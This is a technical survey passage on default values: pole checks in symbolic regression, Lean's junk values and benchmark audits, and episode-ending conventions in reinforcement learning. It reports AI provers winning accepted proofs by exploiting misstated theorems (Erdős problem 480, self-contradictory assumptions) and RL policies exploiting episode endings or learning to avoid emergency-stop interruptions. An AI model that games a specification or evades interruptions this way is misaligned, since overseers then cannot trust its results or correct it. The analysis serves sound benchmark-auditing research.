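Following Keijzer, they called overfitting destructive when a formula's mean squared error on the test set exceeded 100,000. The baseline produced such formulas on 12 of the 15 problems, and did so in 71% of runs on the worst problem. The interval and affine systems each produced them on two problems, in at most 2% of runs, and the full affine system never did.

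A stricter test asks how often a formula did worse than always predicting the average output, which corresponds to a normalised error above 100%. The four hardest problems each had only 20 random training points:

| Target | Protected baseline | Interval | Affine | Full affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + sin((x − 1)(y − 1)) | 83% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 6 sin(x) cos(y) | 98% | 33% | 43% | 4% |
| 8/(2 + x² + y²) | 84% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
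| x³/5 + y³/2 − y − x | 73% | 8% | 4% | 1% |

The gap between the first column and the others exaggerates the effect of the checks, because only the three improved systems used linear scaling. In *Scaled Symbolic Regression*, Keijzer gave a proof that scaling alone should be expected to improve results on every symbolic regression problem. For the logarithm function, the average normalised training error was 25% for the baseline and 2% for each improved system. A check that only discards formulas is unlikely to improve the fit that much, so scaling probably accounts for most of the difference.

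Pennachin and colleagues say that neither scaling nor range analysis was reliable alone, but they give no figures for either one alone. Their results therefore support the combination but don't show how much protected division contributed to the baseline's failures.

The last three columns allow a fairer comparison, since all three systems used scaling. Affine arithmetic did about as well as interval arithmetic when both were used only to detect poles. The large gain came from limiting the output. If the training outputs run from 0 to 10, the full system accepts only formulas whose calculated output stays between −5 and 15. Such a formula can be wrong by at most 15 inside the supplied ranges, wherever the true output lies between 0 and 10. The rule itself therefore largely explains the absence of extreme errors.

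The output limit also excluded useful formulas. For 0.3x sin(2πx) on [−2, 2], the full affine system had an average training error of 72%, compared with 47% and 48% for the systems without the limit. On two of the hardest problems, the interval system found very accurate formulas somewhat more often than the full affine system did.

Better search may make hidden poles more common. On the target x₁ raised to the power x₂, Keijzer's runs without interval arithmetic overfitted destructively 98% of the time, while Pennachin and colleagues saw a rate of at most 7%. They suspect the difference comes from Keijzer's mutation operator, which made frequent small changes to constants. These changes improve the training fit but also make it easier to place a pole between two training points.

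A follow-up by the same authors, *Improved Time Series Prediction and Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic*, forecasts daily wind speeds in two Brazilian cities from past speeds alone. The full affine system beat a constant forecast of the average in all ten runs for each city, while the baseline did so in 60% of runs for one city and 20% for the other. The difference in typical error was small, about 1.97 against 2.00 in the first city, so the main benefit was reliability. Across the time series experiments, the full system needed three to five times as much computation as the baseline. The authors suggest storing the ranges of unchanged branches to reduce this.

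### Repairing formulas instead of discarding them

Dick's experiments also showed why discarding invalid formulas kept training slow. The share of invalid formulas in the population barely fell over 250 generations, because mutation and crossover kept making new ones out of valid parts. For example, if y ranges over [0, 1], replacing 0.5 with −0.5 in x/(y + 0.5) puts the divisor in [−0.5, 0.5], which includes zero. The new constant causes a problem only because it is in the divisor.

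He solved this by using the ranges during the search as well as in scoring. When building a random tree, his system creates the lower branches first and then picks an operation that is safe for their ranges. After each mutation or crossover, it recalculates the range at the node above the change. If the operation there has become invalid, the system tries the others in random order until one works, and then continues up to the root. In the example, it might replace division with multiplication, giving x·(y − 0.5). The formula gets the lowest score only if no operation works. Requiring divisors to have a non-zero type would also block the mutation in the example.

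Dick tested this on eight problems, running each method 100 times on each. On six of them, repair restored training speed to roughly that of protected operators. Test results were usually slightly better than with interval checks alone.

Surprisingly, the repaired runs matched the training performance of protected operators on the Pagie-1 problem. Its target, 1/(1 + x₁⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + x₂⁻⁴), has both inputs in denominators, and their ranges include zero, so the check forbids the formula as written. Dick suggests that the search found a substitute for the forbidden divisions, though he did not examine the evolved formulas.

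Ni objected in 2013 that rejecting bad formulas wastes the effort of generating them. Repairing the formulas reduces this waste. Ni also objected that interval arithmetic misses any discontinuity outside the neighbourhood of a training point. That would be true of a method that checked a small interval around each point, but the checks that Dick and Pennachin and colleagues describe cover the whole range of each input at once.

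### The guarantee depends on the ranges supplied

On three of Dick's eight problems, neither interval method properly controlled errors on the test set. The worst was Ozone, a real dataset for which Dick had estimated each input's range from the training data, and the test data often fell outside that range.

Suppose a training column runs from 2 to 9. The formula 1/(x − 1) passes the interval check, because its divisor lies between 1 and 8. But if a test row has x = 1.01, the formula returns 100, and at x = 1 it is undefined. The interval arithmetic was correct, but the training range did not cover the test data. This is the method's weakest point with real data, because a small sample usually understates the range of later values.

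Dick then repeated the four most troublesome problems with ranges taken from earlier work or measured on the complete dataset. Destructive overfitting disappeared from all four. A few poor formulas remained on Ozone, which he attributes to poor search rather than bad ranges. Measuring the complete dataset means looking at the test inputs, which a practitioner cannot do for future data, so Dick advises using knowledge of the subject instead. For instance, a person's age cannot be negative and is not known to have exceeded 123 years.

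### Limits on formulas in recent systems

Several symbolic regression papers from 2026 control the form of a formula, which does not ensure that its divisors are nonzero. *Discovering parametrizations of implied volatility with symbolic regression* (2026) uses PySR, an open-source package by Miles Cranmer and others, and counts an expression as valid if it contains only permitted operations and obeys limits on nesting and complexity. By that definition, 1/(x − 0.55) is valid whenever division is permitted, even if x can equal 0.55.

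*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) also uses PySR, to find formulas for the motion of protons in collisions between heavy nuclei. It restricts the search to rational functions (ratios of polynomials) with a maximum complexity of 20 and limits on nested powers. These restrictions are meant to make the formulas easier to interpret, but the complexity limit also restricts memorisation. If each node counts as one unit of complexity, the lookup table built from protected division could hold only two points. The limit does not prevent poles, because a short denominator is enough to produce one.

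*A Latent Space Optimization Approach for Symbolic Discovery of Dynamical Models* (2026) treats the search as a constrained optimisation problem. Binary variables assign operations to the nodes of a tree, each constant must stay within fixed bounds, and further constraints set the value of every node at every data point. Because the constraints on node values apply only at the data points, a divisor can reach zero between two data points without violating them.

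Other researchers build limits on the output into the formula. *Composition-Weighted Symbolic Regression for General-Purpose Property Prediction* (2026) adds maximum and minimum functions to the primitives. An electronic band gap, an energy that determines how a material conducts electricity, cannot be negative, and a formula of the form max(0, …) never gives a negative value. Combining the two functions can also keep an output between 0 and 1. This would limit the output near a pole, much as the output limit of Pennachin and colleagues does, but the prediction could still jump from 0 to 1 at the pole.

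Shape constraints go further by requiring a formula to behave in a known way, such as always rising with some input. Interval arithmetic can check this if the formula is differentiable. The derivative of x³ + x is 3x² + 1, which lies in [1, 4] when x lies in [0, 1], so the formula rises throughout that range. *Parsing the Language of Expression* (2025) cites two methods from 2022, one that uses shape constraints to improve extrapolation and another that uses counterexamples to enforce formal constraints. *rEGGression* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring sets of formulas, cites a 2024 method by Martinek and colleagues that applies shape constraints through penalised least squares.

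### Searching first and proving afterwards

*AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) left the interval calculations until after the search. The system evolves short programs that approximate mathematical functions using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 2ˣ, it searched for programs that work on inputs above 0 and up to 1, since a standard method extends such a program to all other inputs. The search scored each candidate on roughly 10,000 sampled inputs, so a candidate with a good score could still divide by zero at an input between the sampled ones.

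The researchers therefore proved that no denominator reaches zero in the best programs. They worked through each program from input to output and located every root of every denominator. The best program with ten operations has three denominators. One is x, and 0 is just outside the permitted inputs. The other two have only complex roots, so no real input makes them zero.

They then used interval arithmetic to bound the error. On a small interval, they calculated the steepest slope the program could have. The program's output anywhere in the interval cannot differ from its output at the midpoint by more than that slope times half the interval's width. If the bound was too loose, they halved the interval and tried again. This proved that the relative error of the ten-operation program is always below 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which makes it accurate to 14 significant figures.

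Splitting also removes some of the false alarms described earlier. If x runs from −2 to 2, the divisor in 1/(1 + x·x) seems able to reach zero. Treating [−2, 0] and [0, 2] separately puts x·x in [0, 4] and the divisor in [1, 5] on each half, so the formula passes.

Checking afterwards also avoids rejecting good programs during the search. The ten-operation program begins by dividing a constant by x, and the result grows without limit as x approaches 0. A check like Keijzer's would have rejected the program for this, although the complete program behaves well near 0. But a search without checks may return no program that anyone can prove safe. That risk was small here because the researchers knew the exact range of inputs and could calculate the correct answer anywhere in it, neither of which is true for someone fitting a formula to wind speeds.

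The proofs cover accuracy but not speed, and in a separate experiment the search for speed came to depend on a compiler convention. Real and colleagues scored programs for 2ˣ on how fast they ran after compilation, and the best was more than three times as fast as the best standard method. The compiler slowed long groups of operations by sending them through an extra step meant for parallel work, but it split the evolved program into two shorter groups and skipped that step for both. The program was also at least 80% faster on other Intel and AMD processors, but those tests all used one compiler stack. A compiler with a different rule for long groups could remove the speed advantage without affecting the proven accuracy.

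## Default values in proof assistants and what AI provers do with them

Proof assistants also give undefined expressions default values, and AI systems that search for proofs can exploit them. A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written as code. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small trusted component called the kernel verifies every accepted proof down to the basic axioms of mathematics (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025, *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*). Mathlib, a library maintained by Lean's users, supplies the standard definitions, including that of division. An AI prover receives a formal statement with a placeholder for the proof, and it succeeds if the kernel accepts the proof it puts there.

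The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it cannot detect a difference between that statement and what its author meant. Default values are a common cause of such differences.

### What mathlib returns outside a function's usual domain

Every function in Lean must return something for every input of its type, so Mathlib uses filler outputs, called junk values, where a function would otherwise be undefined. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) explain that these values are convenient for people who write proofs by hand, because handling the undefined cases properly would make the arguments longer.

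| Expression | Ordinary mathematics | Lean with mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| a/0, for a real number a | undefined | 0 |
| 2 − 3, in the natural numbers | no natural number | 0 |
| n modulo 0 | undefined | n |
| √−1, as a real number | undefined | 0 |
| log 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Dimension of an infinite-dimensional space, as a natural number | no natural number | 0 |

The value of an expression can also depend on the type of its numbers, which Lean often infers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of research problems stated in Lean, gives the example 1/2 · 2, which equals 1 in the rational numbers but 0 in the natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0. If a problem left both the answer and its type open, a prover could submit either number and prove it correct. The benchmark prevents this by fixing the answer's type in advance.

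### How one missing condition changes a theorem

Suppose someone asks for a proof that 1/x² is greater than 0 for every real number x. On paper the claim is true, because readers exclude x = 0 without being told to. In Lean, 1/0² equals 0, so the claim is false. Lean will, however, accept a proof of the absurd-looking claim that 1/x² = 0 for some real number x, because x can be 0. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 to both statements makes the first provable and the second false.

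The one-step proof is correct for mathlib's division. The error is in the statement, which does not express what its author meant. Provers are likely to encounter such errors on open yes-or-no questions, because they can succeed by proving either the claim or its negation. If a general claim fails only at zero, that one case disproves it.

Lean versions before 4.20.0 also had a bug, unrelated to default values, in which the `apply?` command could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Updating Lean fixes the bug but doesn't correct theorem statements that lack a condition.

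Default values can also make a theorem trivial by contradicting its assumptions. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, …. For every positive n, the terms whose index divides n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version also allows n to be 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but the assumption requires it to be 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence can satisfy that assumption, so a prover can derive any conclusion from the case n = 0 and skip the argument that the original problem requires.

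Subtraction in the natural numbers can even reverse an answer. Another FormalMath problem compares two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1, and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is therefore {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The members of N depend on how subtraction works:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5, ordinary subtraction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
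| b² − 4b + 5, subtraction that stops at zero | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In ordinary mathematics, N contains all of M and also the number 1. In Lean, N loses both 1 and 2 and becomes the smaller set. The formal problem still requires a proof that M is a strict subset of N, which is now false.

A statement can also remain true and worth proving while covering less than its author intended. Clason and colleagues found an example in AutoIP, a Lean library on inverse problems (the recovery of causes from indirect measurements) with proofs written by AI agents. The lemma concerns two subspaces, U and V, of a space with a notion of right angles. If U has finite dimension and V has a larger dimension, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in U. The Lean version compared the dimensions as natural numbers, which gave an infinite-dimensional V a dimension of 0. Since no U can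 have a dimension below 0, the formal lemma did not cover infinite-dimensional V, although the original does. They fixed this by using a notion of dimension that can be infinite.

### How often statements contain these hazards

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checkers over five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Some of these exist in several versions, so the audit covered 13 releases with 10,318 entries. It produced 4,833 findings, about 70% of them in four categories:

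| Hazard | Findings |
|---|---|
| Division where the divisor might be zero | 1,518 |
| Natural-number subtraction that might stop at zero | 796 |
| Functions such as square root and logarithm, possibly outside their domain | 540 |
| Integer division that rounds | 538 |

For each division, the checker tries to prove from the theorem's own assumptions that the divisor cannot be zero. An assumption such as b > 0 is enough, even if the statement never mentions b ≠ 0. The checker issues a warning only if this attempt fails, so a warning does not prove that there is an error. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand. In 42 of them, the theorem lacked an assumption that ruled out zero, and in the other 13 the checker had missed one. Even when the assumption is missing, it does not always matter, because some statements remain true and just as hard to prove when the divisor is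 zero.

The totals are a poor measure of the share of defective problems, because the audit counted many problems more than once. MiniF2F appears in seven versions, two of which contain the same formal statements. The paper also gives inconsistent counts for ProverBench. Its main table lists 107 warnings about division, subtraction and function domains, but a later table lists 427 under the same headings.

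For 398 findings, the audit includes a mechanical certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory assumptions. Of these, 199 concern axioms in ProverBench, which are facts that a problem file declares true without proof. A prover could exploit such an axiom by citing it, but this has nothing to do with default values. Another 79 are counterexamples. The audit does not classify the certified defects by cause, so the number due to default values is unknown.

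*Formal Conjectures* gives a better idea of the causes, because it counts errors that people have confirmed and fixed. Of 291 corrected statements, 103 had "semantic" errors, meaning that the writer had misunderstood how Lean represents a type or an operator. Examples include forgetting that Lean's natural numbers contain 0 and that subtraction on them never goes below 0. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. No polynomial satisfied it, because Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and the coefficients above its degree are 0, which is even.

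The largest group, with 140 cases, contained mistranslations such as missing conditions and incorrect quantifiers. Errors involving default values can be hard to assign to a single group, because omitting "n is not zero" may do no harm until Lean assigns a value to 1/n.

### Effects on benchmark scores

Defective statements can raise a prover's score or lower it, making the prover look weaker than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets and corrected them by hand. The two provers tested solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

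Statements that are weaker than intended raise pass rates instead of lowering them. ProofNet contains some of these, and a later version, ProofNet#, repairs them. The provers tested had lower pass rates on the repaired statements. Because defects that raise the score can offset defects that lower it, a benchmark with many defects may still produce a plausible overall score.

Twenty problems and two small models are enough to show the direction of the effect but not its usual size. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* gives a rough idea of the size. It found 14 that did not match their sources:

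- Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as intended.
- Four were unprovable, which capped the possible score at 96%.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

The audit gives 14 as a minimum. Even so, three weakened statements could add at most three points to a score, and the best system tested, Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools, solved 68%. Shortcuts therefore explain little of the reported performance on this benchmark, which expert reviewers check. The problem may be worse on older benchmarks with less review.

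### What provers do with wrongly stated open problems

A faulty statement matters much more when the problem is open, because one accepted proof can lead to a public claim of discovery. Several documented cases come from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues online. *Formal Conjectures* contains Lean translations of some of them.

Problem 480 is the clearest case in which a default value probably supplied the proof. The mathematician John Carlos Baez wrote that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it by exploiting an error in the formalisation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify the error as a condition on the wrong variable: the Lean statement required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. The problem asks whether every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many pairs m and n for which

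|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n)

The mistranslation allowed n to be 0. In that case, the left side is xₘ − xₘ, which is 0, and the right side divides by zero, which Lean gives the default value 0. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which holds for every m, so there are infinitely many pairs. On paper, the same mistake would have been harmless, because 1/0 is undefined.

A prover can also prove the wrong statement when no default value is involved, as happened with Erdős Problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a November 2025 discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether Aristotle's proof of the problem was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the formal statement was right. Aristotle had proved a weaker version than Erdős intended. Erdős himself had left out a key condition in two of the three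 papers where he posed the problem. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

Ambiguous wording can also lead a prover to prove an unintended version of a problem. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formalised Erdős problems. In problems 125 and 741(i), the word "density" could mean several things, and the agent first found proofs for an unintended reading. After the wording was changed to "lower density" and "upper density", the agent solved the corrected versions too. A prover that proves an unintended version may therefore still be able to prove the intended one.

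Zero can also cause trouble when a function is defined at zero. An early version of CombiBench included a competition problem about a repeating sequence, with an assumption meant to say that N was the sequence's shortest period. The Lean version said that no number below N, including 0, was a period. Shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period, and the assumption contradicted itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model-generated proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines and concludes the theorem from it, without using any of the problem's combinatorics. CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

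The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* use this tendency to find errors. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and people examine whatever it finds. The maintainers report that they mainly find faulty statements this way. People usually check a surprising proof of an open problem, but a prover may produce thousands of proofs during training that nobody reads.

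### Screening statements during training

Reinforcement learning can reward proofs that exploit a faulty statement. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that received a reward of 1 for any complete proof Lean accepted and −1 otherwise. Under this rule, a proof that exploits a default value gets the same reward as one that solves the intended problem.

ByteDance also filtered the training problems by difficulty, excluding those that an earlier version of the model proved more than three times and those it could not prove under any prompt. The filter was meant to concentrate training on useful problems, but it should also remove many faulty statements. A default-value shortcut tends to make a problem very easy, and a counterexample at zero makes it impossible to prove. Faulty statements of moderate difficulty could still pass.

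Seed-Prover 1.5 screens for junk values directly when it splits a theorem into parts. A separate "sketch model" proposes smaller lemmas, which the prover tries to prove one by one. During the sketch model's training, a prover that works in ordinary mathematical language checked the lemmas, and a sketch failed if any of its lemmas was invalid. This check could miss a lemma that is true on paper but false in Lean, such as the claim that 1/x² is always positive.

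A language model also scored each sketch's quality on several factors, including "Lean junk value analysis". A sketch earned a reward only if it contained at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and had a quality score of at least 0.7. Because junk values were only one factor in that score, a sketch with a junk-value problem might still pass if it did well on the others.

### Checking statements before and after a proof

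Static checkers like those in the audit take little compute and can check a whole benchmark before any prover is run on it. The division checker would probably have flagged problem 480, where nothing ruled out n = 0. But these checkers find only the hazards they are programmed to detect. The published set covers division, subtraction, square roots and logarithms, among others, but not the dimension of a vector space, so it would have missed the lemma in AutoIP.

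Language models can look for a wider range of errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave several models 92 problems with labelled errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models seem to do better. In three rounds of review, each covering more than 200 definitions and results in AutoIP, Claude Opus 5.5 found only one mismatch between the formal and informal versions. Clason and colleagues attribute this partly to reorganising the library, which made each review task smaller. But an earlier AI review had accepted a definition that the researchers later replaced because it was awkward to use and returned a junk value of 0 outside its proper domain.

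Tests can expose some errors in a formal statement without anyone judging what it means. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few known terms of the sequence. This test would catch a default value that changed one of those terms, but not one that affected only later terms.

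AutoIP uses a different test, in which a program requires one example that satisfies a formal statement's assumptions and another that does not. The FormalMath problem about sums over divisors would fail, because no sequence satisfies its assumption. The dimension lemma would pass, because its assumption can hold when V is finite-dimensional. Clason and colleagues point out that this lemma would also pass a check that traces every formal assumption back to the original text. The assumption was in the text, and only the library's definition of dimension had changed its meaning.

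For this reason, mathematicians often keep control of the final statement even when AI writes the proof. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof for Erdős problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits. For each of the nine Erdős problems that their agent solved, Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts check the formal statement afterwards.

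Clason and colleagues note that a person can correctly write or check a statement by hand only if they know the junk value of every function in it. Even specialists can get these values wrong. The benchmark audit lists the logarithm as 0 for every number at or below zero, but mathlib uses 0 as the junk value only at zero. For a negative number, it takes the logarithm of the absolute value, as Koza's protected logarithm does.

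Clason and colleagues therefore try to keep junk values out of their statements. New functions in AutoIP take values only on their natural domains, and theorems include conditions that exclude mathlib's junk values. This makes the proofs longer, but AI agents write them, so the extra length adds little work for people. Junk values save people work when writing proofs, which matters less as AI takes over that work, but people who read the statements still have to remember what each function returns outside its domain. Some systems avoid the problem for division by requiring a proof that the divisor is not zero.

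## Episode endings, time limits and determinism in reinforcement learning environments

Reinforcement learning also relies on a default value, because a learning algorithm must assume something about what happens after a task ends. In a reinforcement learning environment, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state until the environment resets. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

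r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, often 0.99, keeps this sum finite even if the episode never ends. The value of a state, written V(s), is the agent's expected return from that state onwards.

### What the end of an episode is worth

Many algorithms learn values one step at a time. If an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards the target

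r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. Using the estimate V(s′) in place of rewards the agent has not yet received is known as bootstrapping. When d is 1 the second term disappears, so everything after the end is worth zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same convention as an "absorbing state" that the agent enters at the end, never leaves and earns nothing in.

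The effect of giving terminal states a value of zero depends on the other rewards. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.99, continuing for ever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, while ending now is worth 0, so the agent tries to end the episode, though perhaps not in the way the designer wanted. If the goal is 50 steps away and reaching it gives a bonus of 50, the discounted step rewards add up to −39.5 and the discounted bonus is 30.6, for a total of −8.9. Stepping into a nearby pit that ends the episode gives a total of −1, so the pit is the better choice.

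If every step earns 1 instead, continuing for ever is worth 100, so an agent that could finish the task for a bonus of 50 does better by never finishing.

In a task that cannot end, adding 2 to every reward would raise the value of every state by the same amount (200 with a discount factor of 0.99) and leave the best policy unchanged. In a task with endings, the same change turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, which can make the agent prefer prolonging the episode to ending it. The convention that no reward follows an ending works well when the designer chooses rewards with it in mind. For example, a reward of −1 per step teaches an agent to take the shortest route through a maze if the goal is the only way out.

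### Time limits treated as endings

Designers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps so that the agent practises from many starting states. If the code sets the termination flag d to 1 at that point, the learning target leaves out all future reward, although the task could have continued. With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and no natural ending, the last target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the code sets it to 1.

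The agent usually cannot observe how much time remains, so it receives contradictory targets for the same state. If one visit in 200 falls on the time limit, the estimated value settles at about 67 instead of 100.

Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input if the time limit is part of the task, as in a race to cover the most ground in 300 steps. If the limit exists only to help training, they recommend that the algorithm keep bootstrapping when time runs out, which means setting the termination flag d to 0.

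"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three agents in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move has a penalty of 1, staying put has none, and an episode lasts at most three steps. The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it has too few steps left to get there. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input stays put in those cases. An agent that bootstraps at the time limit heads for the corner worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

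The effect was larger on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, an agent that bootstrapped at the time limit could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Bootstrapping also clearly outperformed the standard method when training episodes lasted 300 steps.

By contrast, an agent that could observe the remaining time in a 300-step version of Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This is the right policy for a 300-step episode, because the agent lands after the episode ends and loses no reward, but it would fail if the simulation continued. Showing the agent the remaining time therefore removes the contradictory targets but lets the policy exploit the ending.

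Mishandled time limits can also be mistaken for a problem with stored experience. Zhang and Sutton had found that learning deteriorated when an algorithm stored and reused too much past experience. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a grid task, but when they bootstrapped at the time limit, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference. As an agent improves, it runs out of time in different places, so old records of timeouts become misleading if the algorithm treats them as real endings.

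### Reward bias in imitation learning

Counting the reward after an episode ends as zero causes more trouble when the algorithm also learns the reward function, because the designer cannot choose rewards that account for the ending. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator estimates the probability D that each step came from an expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward increases with D. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

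Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how this reward can favour a learner that dawdles. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. The expert's return is 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, but the learner's detour earns the 0.69 twice and brings its return to 2.44. (The paper uses base-10 logarithms, which do not affect the comparison.)

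On tasks that reward survival, the same bias can make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward regardless of the expert's behaviour. The agent still scored about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly, so a respectable score on Hopper is weak evidence that imitation has worked.

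On a task that required a simulated robot arm to reach a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Another common reward, log D, is never positive and has the opposite bias, encouraging the agent to end the episode early. A third formula can produce either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and agents again tend to end episodes early.

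Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming zero reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. They added this state to the records of both expert and learner, with a marker to identify it, and let the discriminator set its reward. If experts finish the task, the discriminator now classifies being finished as expert behavior and rewards it accordingly. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

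Treating an interruption as the end of an episode can distort what a policy learns. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes a policy that an expert can interrupt with an emergency stop, so that it provokes fewer interruptions while staying close to its original behaviour. One test set the added reward to zero throughout but marked each interruption as terminal. The policy still learned to avoid interruptions, and its success rate at the task collapsed. Ending the episode acted as a penalty because it cut off everything the policy could have gained afterwards. The paper concludes that interruptions should not count as terminal.

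### Separate flags for endings and time limits

OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between environments and learning algorithms, did not clearly distinguish a natural ending from a timeout. Its successor, Gymnasium (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), defines termination as an ending that depends on the state, such as success or failure, and truncation as a cutoff based on time. An algorithm can then set d to 1 only for termination.

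Someone still has to decide whether an ending counts as a termination or a truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. Treating the finish as a truncation makes the agent drive as though the race will continue, which is slower but safer. Either choice can be right, depending on what the agent will have to do after training.

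Researchers face a similar decision with Atari games, where a player usually has several lives. Some end a training episode when the agent loses one life, to teach it to avoid dying, while others wait until the game is over. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends waiting, partly because earlier work had found that ending episodes at each lost life could harm performance.

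Separate flags are also not enough if the final state is missing. Many environments reset automatically to save time, so the observation they return after a timeout belongs to the next episode, and bootstrapping from it would use the value of the wrong state. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library of fast environments, therefore stores the final observation separately. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots from stored experience, also keeps the final state. It recalculates that state's value each time the algorithm reuses the record, because a value calculated earlier would be out of date.

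### Ending errors in current software

The distinction between true endings and time limits is now well known, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the "most consequential implementation detail" in the field. But it is still easy to write code that ignores it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives sample code with a single "done" flag and a test that the target equals the immediate reward whenever the flag is set. The test is correct if the flag marks only true endings. If a programmer also sets the flag at time limits, the test will pass at those steps only when the target is wrong.

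Even the length of the limit can change results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five versions of PPO, a popular learning algorithm, on 56 Atari games. The three best versions differed significantly on nine games. One of them, OpenAI's Baselines, used Gym, whose default allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the other two used Gymnasium, which stops at 108,000. Giving Baselines the same limit removed the significant differences on three games:

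| Game | Baselines, original limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames | The other two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 881,192 and 946,388 |
| Double Dunk | −13.4 | −3.0 | −2.7 and −3.4 |
| Tennis | −14.2 | −3.9 | −4.2 and −4.2 |

A researcher unaware of the limits could easily have credited Baselines with a better algorithm on Atlantis. When Hundal and colleagues reported the remaining differences, developers of the other two versions found two more inconsistencies that might explain them, one involving timeouts.

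Errors of this kind are hard to notice. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted the data passing between environments and training code. For one fault, they reported every time limit as a true ending in three training runs on Pendulum, a simple balancing task. Two checks of the learning curves, one for sufficient improvement and one for unusual final scores, missed the fault in all three runs, though the trained networks differed from those of fault-free runs.

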